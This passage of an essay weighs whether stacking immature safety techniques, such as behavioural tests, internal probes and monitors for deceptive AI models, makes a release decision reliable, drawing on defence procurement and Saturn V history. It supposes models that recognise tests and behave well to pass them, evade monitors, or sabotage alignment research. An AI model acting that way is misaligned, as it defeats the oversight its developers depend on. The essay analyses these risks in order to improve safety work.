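The reply also doesn't answer Wentworth. A combined method may keep every guarantee of its parts and still fail on a hard case that none of those guarantees covers. And a technique that works can make the combined method succeed only if somebody has invented that technique.

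DragonGod and Nardo also disagreed about how many techniques to use. DragonGod preferred combinations without redundant parts, where a part is redundant if the others already provide all its guarantees. Nardo expected more parts to make the AI safer but less competent, and wanted the largest combination that left it competent enough. DragonGod's preference makes sense if the guarantees are certain, but if they might be false, a redundant part is a backup. Nardo's rule therefore suits immature techniques better, at least while the parts don't interfere with each other.

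Charlie Steiner raised the separate problem that people usually picture layered safety as blocking accidents that would disturb a working system. Blocking accidents doesn't make an AI with the wrong goals friendly, because its goals would be wrong even without an accident. DragonGod answered that many safeguards are meant for an AI with the wrong goals and only need to contain it.

Steiner's point counts more against layers that try to give an AI good goals than against the company's monitors. When a monitor flags a problem, the company can withhold the model, which is safe as long as the model can't do harm before release.

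### Testing behaviour and looking inside

The company could use a behavioural test, which examines what the model does, as one layer and an internal method, such as a probe, as another. The internal method might catch a model that recognises the behavioural test and behaves well to pass it, so the two layers would probably fail together less often than two behavioural tests would.

A company may let an alarm from a model's internals stop a release only if the model's behaviour confirms it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from internals is unlikely to convince the relevant people unless it rests at least partly on behaviour. The company would then be requiring both monitors to agree, while believing that either one could stop a release. If each monitor independently catches 90% of deceptive models, requiring both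 to agree catches 81% of them instead of 99%.

The company could avoid this by deciding beforehand how to respond if only the internal alarm goes off, such as by delaying while the team investigates. The team could also use the alarm to choose which behaviour to test, just as explanations of Claude's activity led researchers to the mistranslated training data. Each method would then make the other more useful, although the two would no longer be independent.

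Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods which match features or circuits to beliefs, desires and intentions are too fragile, and that interpretability must be grounded in behaviour. This grounding would make the internal method more trustworthy, but it could also increase the overlap between what that method misses and what behavioural tests miss. If the company trains its probe on cases of deception that behavioural tests have found, the probe may miss the same kinds of deception as those tests. The company could reduce this problem by including examples from other sources, such as models trained to deceive in ways that the tests don't cover.

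### What each extra layer costs

Every safeguard in a product uses computing power, needs people to maintain it and may slow the model's answers. The company has to decide whether to run five or 50, often without knowing how well any of them will work at scale.

*Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* presents a more optimistic view of systems that use a language model to carry out tasks. It lists several layers that developers could add with few extra resources, including oversight of the model's written reasoning, training such as RLHF, and goals stated in plain language. It also recommends using separate copies of a language model in different roles. A developer who already has the model can set up another copy fairly easily, but copies of the same model probably share many blind spots. The three techniques in Dung and Mai's table that require few extra resources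 overlap for a similar reason, since all three rely on the standard way of training language models.

When layers share failures, the benefit of each extra layer shrinks much faster than its cost. In the beta-factor example, the second monitor lowers the miss rate by 7.4 percentage points, the third by 0.6 and the fourth by 0.05. If each monitor costs the same to run, the company would do better to spend the fourth monitor's budget on finding out what the first three have in common.

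## When the worry is justified

Teams usually already have a method that works some of the time and must decide whether to add an unproven stage to it. Suppose the company has a probe that catches 60% of deceptive models, and its researchers propose a filter to remove irrelevant activity from the probe's input. The probe would catch 90% if the filter worked, but none if the filter failed and removed the evidence of deception too.

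### A rule for adding a stage

Let *p* be the chance that the new stage works. Let *b* be the success rate of the old method, *g* the success rate when the new stage works, and *r* the success rate when it is broken. Then:

P(success with the new stage) = p × g + (1 − p) × r

The addition pays if this is greater than *b*, which means:

p > (b − r) / (g − r)

If a broken filter ruins the result, *r* is zero, and the filter has to work more than 0.6 / 0.9 = 67% of the time. If the team notices every breakdown and goes back to the unfiltered probe, *r* is 0.6, so the filter can only help, apart from the resources needed to build and run it. If the team notices half of the breakdowns, *r* is 0.3. With a filter that works half the time, the method then catches 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of deceptive models, the same as the probe alone.

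| Breakdowns the team notices | Reliability the new stage needs |
|---|---|
| None | More than 67% |
| A quarter | More than 60% |
| Half | More than 50% |
| Three quarters | More than 33% |
| Nine in ten | More than 17% |
| All | Any |

If nobody notices when a new stage breaks down and each breakdown ruins the result, the stage has to work more often than the existing method does, even if it would make that method perfect whenever it worked. A team whose method works 95% of the time should therefore almost never add an immature stage of this kind, while a team whose method works 20% of the time has much less to lose. The smaller the promised gain, the more reliable the stage has to be. If the filter would raise the catch rate only from 60% to 66%, it would have to work about 91% of the time to break even.

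A stage can also be worth including without any fallback if its failures do little harm. Zhang and colleagues' dashboard system, for example, often found the right item even when its first stage had failed its own test.

Checks for breakdowns can also be wrong. At the break-even point above, suppose the team also wrongly rejects the filter in a fifth of the cases where it works and goes back to the plain probe. The catch rate drops to 57%, so the filter now does slight harm.

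The harm done by an error changes the threshold only if the new stage makes a worse kind of error than the old method. If the probe fails by missing a deceptive model with or without the filter, making a miss more harmful affects both methods equally. Suppose instead that the old method gives the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise gives no answer. The new stage raises this to 90% when it works, but gives a wrong answer that people act on when it is broken. If one wrong answer does as much harm as five right answers do good, and p is the chance that the stage works, the stage is worth adding only when 0.9p − 5(1 − p) is more than 0.6. That requires p to be above about 95%, compared with 67% if a broken stage gave no answer.

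For an immature technique, nobody knows *p*. Suppose the filter is equally likely to be a poor one that works 50% of the time or a good one that works 90% of the time. On average it works 70% of the time, which is just enough for adding it to raise the expected catch rate, from 60% to 63%. If the team first tests the filter and keeps it only if it is good, the expected catch rate is 70.5%, so most of the benefit comes from the test. The test can be small, because on 20 models trained to deceive, the probe would catch about 16 with a good filter and about nine with a poor one.

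### What the defence records measure

Engineers have often built unproven parts into large projects, and in US weapons programmes this has been associated with larger cost increases. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress and reviews the most expensive weapons programmes every year. It generally calls a technology mature once a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. In 2007 it reported that costs had risen by 32.3% in programmes that began development with immature technologies, and by 2.6% in those that began with mature ones. A year earlier, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* had put average growth in research and development costs at 34.9% for programmes with immature technologies.

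The large gap between 32.3% and 2.6% is only partial evidence for the compounding-failure argument. GAO compared programmes that had immature technologies with programmes that had none, so the figures support the premise that immature techniques cause trouble but don't show how the trouble grows with their number. The mature group was also small, since only 16% of systems in the 2007 review had fully mature technologies at the start. Programmes that depend on new technology are probably more ambitious in other ways too, which could also raise their costs.

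GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) shows that the pattern has lasted. It covers a fast-track route that the Defense Department created to produce prototypes or working equipment within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered this route with immature technologies. GAO checked eight programmes still on the route, and seven had technologies that needed further development. Its example of a success is the F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technologies and reached full production within five years. The F-15EX is an updated 1970s aircraft, so it was an easier project in any case.

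GAO also reports that when an immature part would delay a product, leading companies deliver the product without it and add the part to a later version. The US Navy did something similar with a torpedo. It had been developing a more lethal weapon and an advanced propulsion system together, and the propulsion system took longer than planned. In August 2025 the Navy split the programme in two. The first version will use the propulsion system already in service, so the Navy now has a fallback for the unproven one.

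### The carrier with everything new

The Navy did the opposite with the aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford. The original plan was to introduce new technologies gradually over several ships, GAO's Paul Francis told a Senate committee (Francis 2015, *Ford Class Aircraft Carrier*), but in 2002 the Defense Department decided to put them all on the first one. The ship got an electromagnetic catapult instead of a steam one, new gear for stopping aircraft as they land, and a new kind of radar.

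In 2007, before the Navy signed the construction contract, GAO warned that key technologies were immature and that the budget was too low. By 2015 the carrier's expected cost had risen 23%, from $10.5 billion to $12.9 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Ford (CVN-78) Class Aircraft Carrier Program* (2019) put it at about $13.1 billion.

Francis describes how trouble in one part of the project spread to others. Problems in developing the new systems delayed their tests on land by years, but the Navy delayed construction by only a few months, so it had to produce some systems before those tests had shown that they worked. Engineers were then testing equipment on land while the same equipment was already on the ship, and any fault they found required changes during the most expensive phase of construction. The shipyard also had to do work out of order because systems were late,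 which added to the cost.

The technologies eventually matured, but their reliability on the ship was still unproven. In June 2020, UPI (2020) reported GAO's finding that the Navy was "still struggling to demonstrate the reliability" of the catapult, the gear for stopping aircraft and the radar.

One comparison counts against blaming compounding for the Ford's overrun, even though the ship looks like a clear case of it. According to Francis, the first ships of other recent classes had overrun their budgets by about 28%, so the Ford did slightly better than usual. Those ships are a poor control group because some of them also had immature technologies. Still, anyone who blames the Ford's overrun on the number of new systems has to explain why ships with fewer of them did no better.

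Francis mostly blames incentives. Programmes compete for money, and those that promise a lot for a low price tend to win it. By the time anyone knows the real cost, the government has spent too much to stop. When the Navy asked for construction funds for the Ford, it had already received $3.7 billion and built 13% of the ship's structural units. The shipbuilder's 2007 estimate was 22% higher than the Navy's, even though it left out the new technologies that the government was going to supply. An unrealistic budget therefore probably caused a good part of the overrun. In 2017, GAO attributed the cost growth to problems with technology, design and construction, made worse by an optimistic estimate.

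### Why an overrun is not a failure

An overrun shows only that a project cost more than predicted. The Navy still got its carrier, and Francis says the American system for buying weapons produces some weapons that are "the best in the world", though late, expensive and less capable than promised. Some projects do end with little to show. GAO reports that in late 2025 an Air Force official recommended cancelling a GPS satellite control system after 13 years and more than $7 billion. But most of the overruns in these records were on projects that continued.

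The difference depends on whether people notice breakdowns and can fix them. If five stages each work 70% of the time, a chain of them with no repairs works 17% of the time. If the team notices every breakdown and gets one more attempt at the broken stage, with the same odds, each stage works 91% of the time and the chain works 62% of the time. The team makes 30% more attempts on average, so if every attempt costs the same, the budget grows by 30%. (The similarity to GAO's figures is a coincidence.) Unreliable stages still do harm in this case, mostly by increasing the budget.

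The company's monitor might never go over budget in this way. If it fails silently, nobody sees a reason to spend more on it, and the same unreliability leads to wrong verdicts instead of higher costs. The defence records may therefore understate the danger of immature techniques in a safety method. They come from projects where a failure, such as a catapult that doesn't launch aircraft, is hard to overlook.

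### The Saturn V

The Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, is the usual counterexample. Rocket engineers had tested one stage at a time, flying a live first stage with dummies on top and adding the next live stage only after that worked. In 1963 George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, ordered "all-up" testing instead, in which the first Saturn V would fly with all three stages live and an Apollo spacecraft on top. Experienced engineers thought this reckless, but the first flight, in November 1967, succeeded. The third flight, in December 1968, carried astronauts around the Moon.

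The chain rule explains why Mueller's decision makes sense. A rocket eventually has to fly with all of its stages live. If each of three stages works 90% of the time, that flight has a 73% chance of success however many partial flights come before it, unless engineers learn something from them that improves the odds. They learn nothing about the real second stage by flying a dummy. With all-up testing, they have a 90% chance of seeing the second stage run on the first flight.

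The stages were also more mature than the story suggests. NASA had fired each of them on the ground, and the third stage had already flown on a smaller rocket. It was mainly the combination that was new, and nobody could test that without flying it.

The second flight, in April 1968, showed why that test was necessary. Two of the five engines on the second stage shut down early, and the engine on the third stage failed to restart. Engineers found that a small fuel line had broken in each stage. The line had passed every ground test because frost formed on it and damped its vibrations, but no frost formed in the vacuum of space. The broken line explained the loss of only one of the second-stage engines, and crossed wires had shut down the other, which was healthy. The flight exposed both a shared failure and a faulty connection between parts, which ground tests of single stages had missed.

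The flight had no crew, so no one died. The engineers had recordings from the onboard instruments, could reproduce the fault in a vacuum chamber, and fixed it before the rocket carried people. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket, the N1, also flew with all of its stages live, but its engineers never fired the complete first stage on the ground. All four launches failed while the first stage was still burning. The N1 also had a smaller budget, so the missing ground test may not fully explain the failures.

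NASA and the Navy both combined many new parts at once. NASA tested the parts, then tested the combination without a crew, and only then relied on it. The Navy started building the Ford before it had finished testing the parts, and tested and repaired them on a ship it had already committed to. This difference in testing seems to explain the outcomes better than the number of new parts does. The comparison is a little unfair to the Navy, since people judge the Saturn V by whether it flew and the Ford by whether it kept to its budget. The Saturn V is also a single famous success, so it can't show how often all-up testing works.

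A safety team can follow NASA's order of work by running an immature pipeline from end to end on models with known flaws, as early as it likes, provided that no release depends on the result. Such tests can still mislead, because a planted flaw may be easier to catch than a natural one, just as the air on the ground hid the fuel line's weakness.

### Research and reliance

In 2026, GAO advised that fast-track programmes should start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. It didn't tell the Defense Department to stop working on immature technologies. The same distinction applies to the compounding-failure argument, since a method can be too unreliable to base a release decision on and still be well worth studying.

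Richard Ngo defended studying interpretability in his reply to Segerie's critique of it. He thought Segerie was using "the wrong type of reasoning" for new science, because breakthroughs open up uses nobody could have foreseen. Before people understood electricity, nobody could have listed its applications, and Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo considered interpretability the best chance of a principled understanding of deep learning (the technique behind current AI systems), and thought this was reason enough to pursue it. He also complained that safety researchers tend to reason backwards from the outcome they want and spend too little time on work that gives them useful feedback now. He agreed with Segerie, however, that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

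Segerie answered that this "proves too much", because supporters of any line of research can say it might have unforeseeable uses. To choose between research directions, people have to list each one's main difficulties and weigh its likely benefits against its harms. He granted that interpretability might be the best route to understanding deep learning, but still thought the field was neglecting other kinds of safety work.

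Segerie is right that a funder can't use unforeseeable benefits to choose between projects. Ngo can point out that SAEs later worked better than Segerie had expected. On the narrower question of compounding, Ngo has the better case, because a company that relies on a chain needs every stage to work, while a funder can benefit if only one project succeeds. If a funder backs ten independent projects, each with a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and any that fail may still teach people something.

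Shimi would not bet on any current proposal for making advanced AI safe, but he thinks the field is making progress. One of his examples is Copernicus, whose theory that the Earth moves around the Sun at first predicted observations less well than the older system. On that account, an astronomer who needed predictions should have kept using the older system, but one who wanted a better theory could reasonably have worked on the new one. Shimi borrows the term "productive mistakes" for ideas that are wrong in a useful way. His examples are all ideas that eventually proved useful, and he expects most unpromising ideas to be worthless. Scientists also had observations that could show where Copernicus was wrong, and a mistake is much less productive if nobody can detect it.

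People can also come to rely on unproven research without anyone deciding that they should. GAO found that the Defense Department had largely been using its fast-track route to develop immature technologies, because programmes had no other good way to mature them. A safety team with a release date and only research tools could similarly end up relying on those tools.

### A research plan that is a chain

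The case of the ten long shots assumes that each can succeed alone. Some research plans need several results at once, and the plan of the Alignment Research Center is one. ARC wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, and then train the model until the estimate is very low. Testing a model on examples is a poor way to measure rare disasters, because the disaster may never occur in the test. ARC hopes to calculate the rate from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. One of its researchers, writing for himself, lists what the plan needs and how far each part has got:

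| Ingredient | Progress so far |
|---|---|
| Methods that estimate a network's behaviour from its weights | Better than testing on samples, for a simple type of network averaged over random weights |
| Tools that notice structure as training creates it, and use it to improve the estimates | ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example |
| A way to deal with real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot | Little concrete work, but ARC now has definite technical questions to answer |
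| A mathematical definition of good outputs | The most neglected part, with no way to test ideas for years |
| Optional: a tool that tells whether outputs look good for the right reasons | Nobody has managed to state the idea precisely |

The plan fails if any of the first four ingredients fails. Giving each a 50% chance would put the plan's chance at about 6%, but those would be the kind of guesses people make when they commit the multiple-stage fallacy. The ingredients probably also help one another. In the simplest case of real inputs, for example, the researcher says that ARC can use samples to infer what the inputs are like, which leaves a standard problem for the first ingredient.

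When a plan needs every part to work, the team should usually try the part most likely to fail first. Suppose a plan has four parts that take a year each. One has a 20% chance of success and the others have 80% each, and the team gives up at the first failure. The whole plan has about a 10% chance in any order. But if the team starts with the doubtful part, it spends an average of about 1.5 years before it succeeds or gives up, compared with about three years if it leaves that part until last.

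By this account, ARC has made the most progress on the first ingredient and spent very little time on the third and fourth. This is partly excusable, because the researcher thinks productive work on the fourth requires a good understanding of how the other methods would function. He also says that continued failure to find good small examples of the second would be "a huge red flag", so ARC could learn early that the plan is in trouble. Nobody currently depends on the plan. If it fails, ARC loses its researchers' time, and a method that estimates a network's behaviour better than sampling would still be useful mathematics.

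### Stages that nobody can check

ARC can test its estimates on a small network by comparing them with the network's actual behaviour, but it can't test a definition of good outputs that way. This difference is central to Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He hopes that AI systems as capable as the best human experts could do much of that work safely, but people would then need to know whether the AI's research was good.

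Carlsmith thinks people have a fair chance of judging research correctly when it makes predictions they can test by experiment or rests on mathematics they can verify. Humanity has a good record of judging such work in physics and biology. He calls the rest "conceptual" research, which includes identifying new ways AI could become dangerous and judging an overall safety strategy. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, and their record at that is much weaker, as the lasting disagreements in philosophy suggest. The boundary between testable and conceptual research moves over time. Claims about deceptive AI were once almost entirely theoretical, but researchers can now test some of them.

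Experiments help a team apply the rule for adding a stage by letting it measure how often the stage works and helping it notice when the stage breaks. For a conceptual stage, the team has no measured reliability and no dependable way to detect failure. The number of stages that nobody can check may therefore be a better guide to a pipeline's risk than the number of new techniques in it. A team could reasonably prefer six immature stages that it can test individually to two that it can assess only by argument.

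Carlsmith proposes using the first kind of research to support the second. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on ways of supervising AI, such as having AI systems help people evaluate work that is too hard for them to evaluate alone. People could then judge conceptual research using the methods that worked best. He admits that such experiments are harder to run in subjects like philosophy, where the right answer is hard to establish. Researchers may have to study easier subjects and hope that the lessons carry over, which adds another uncertain step to the plan.

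He is also more hopeful about getting useful experimental work than conceptual work from an AI that may be trying to sabotage the work. People can check an experiment's results without trusting whoever ran it, but with a philosophical argument they would depend more on knowing that its author was honest.

Even a well-tested method usually has a conceptual stage at the end. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. Carlsmith thinks any safety case for an automated researcher is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement of the risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this without major conceptual breakthroughs. The company faces the same step when it uses evidence from models trained to deceive to draw conclusions about a model whose deception developed by itself.

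### The conditions

The worry about combining immature techniques is strong or weak depending on six features of the method and its use:

| Feature | The worry is strong if | The worry is weak if |
|---|---|---|
| Need for each part | Every part must work | Some parts have backups, or their errors hardly affect the result |
| Reliability of the parts | Nobody has measured it on hard cases | The team has measured it on hard cases, using the output of the stage before |
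| End-to-end test | The team has run none, or only easy ones | The whole method has done well on hard cases with known answers |
| Signs of failure | A failure looks like a normal result | A failure is obvious, or an independent check catches it |
| Fallback | Nothing can replace a broken part | An older method can take over |
| Cost of an error | People act on a wrong result and can't undo the harm | A wrong result costs little, or people can correct it later |

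These features don't count equally. If the method doesn't need all of its parts, the argument doesn't apply in its basic form, whatever the method's other features. A good end-to-end test can make up for missing measurements of the parts. A fallback is of little use if the team doesn't notice that the method has failed.

The Saturn V's second flight did badly on some of these features. The rocket needed all three stages to work and had no backup if one failed. But flying was a reasonable risk because the failures were obvious, nobody was on board, and the flight was itself the end-to-end test. It would have been a much worse risk with astronauts on board.

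The worry about the company's monitor can also be strong or weak, depending on how the company uses it. The worry is strong on every row of the table if the monitor is the only basis for releasing a model and the company has never tried it on models known to be deceptive. If the company instead uses it to pick out conversations for people to read, and keeps all its other checks, a missed feature leaves the company about where it would have been without the monitor, and a false lead wastes an hour of someone's time. But if the company later cuts the other checks because the monitor has found nothing for a year, it is relying on the monitor again.
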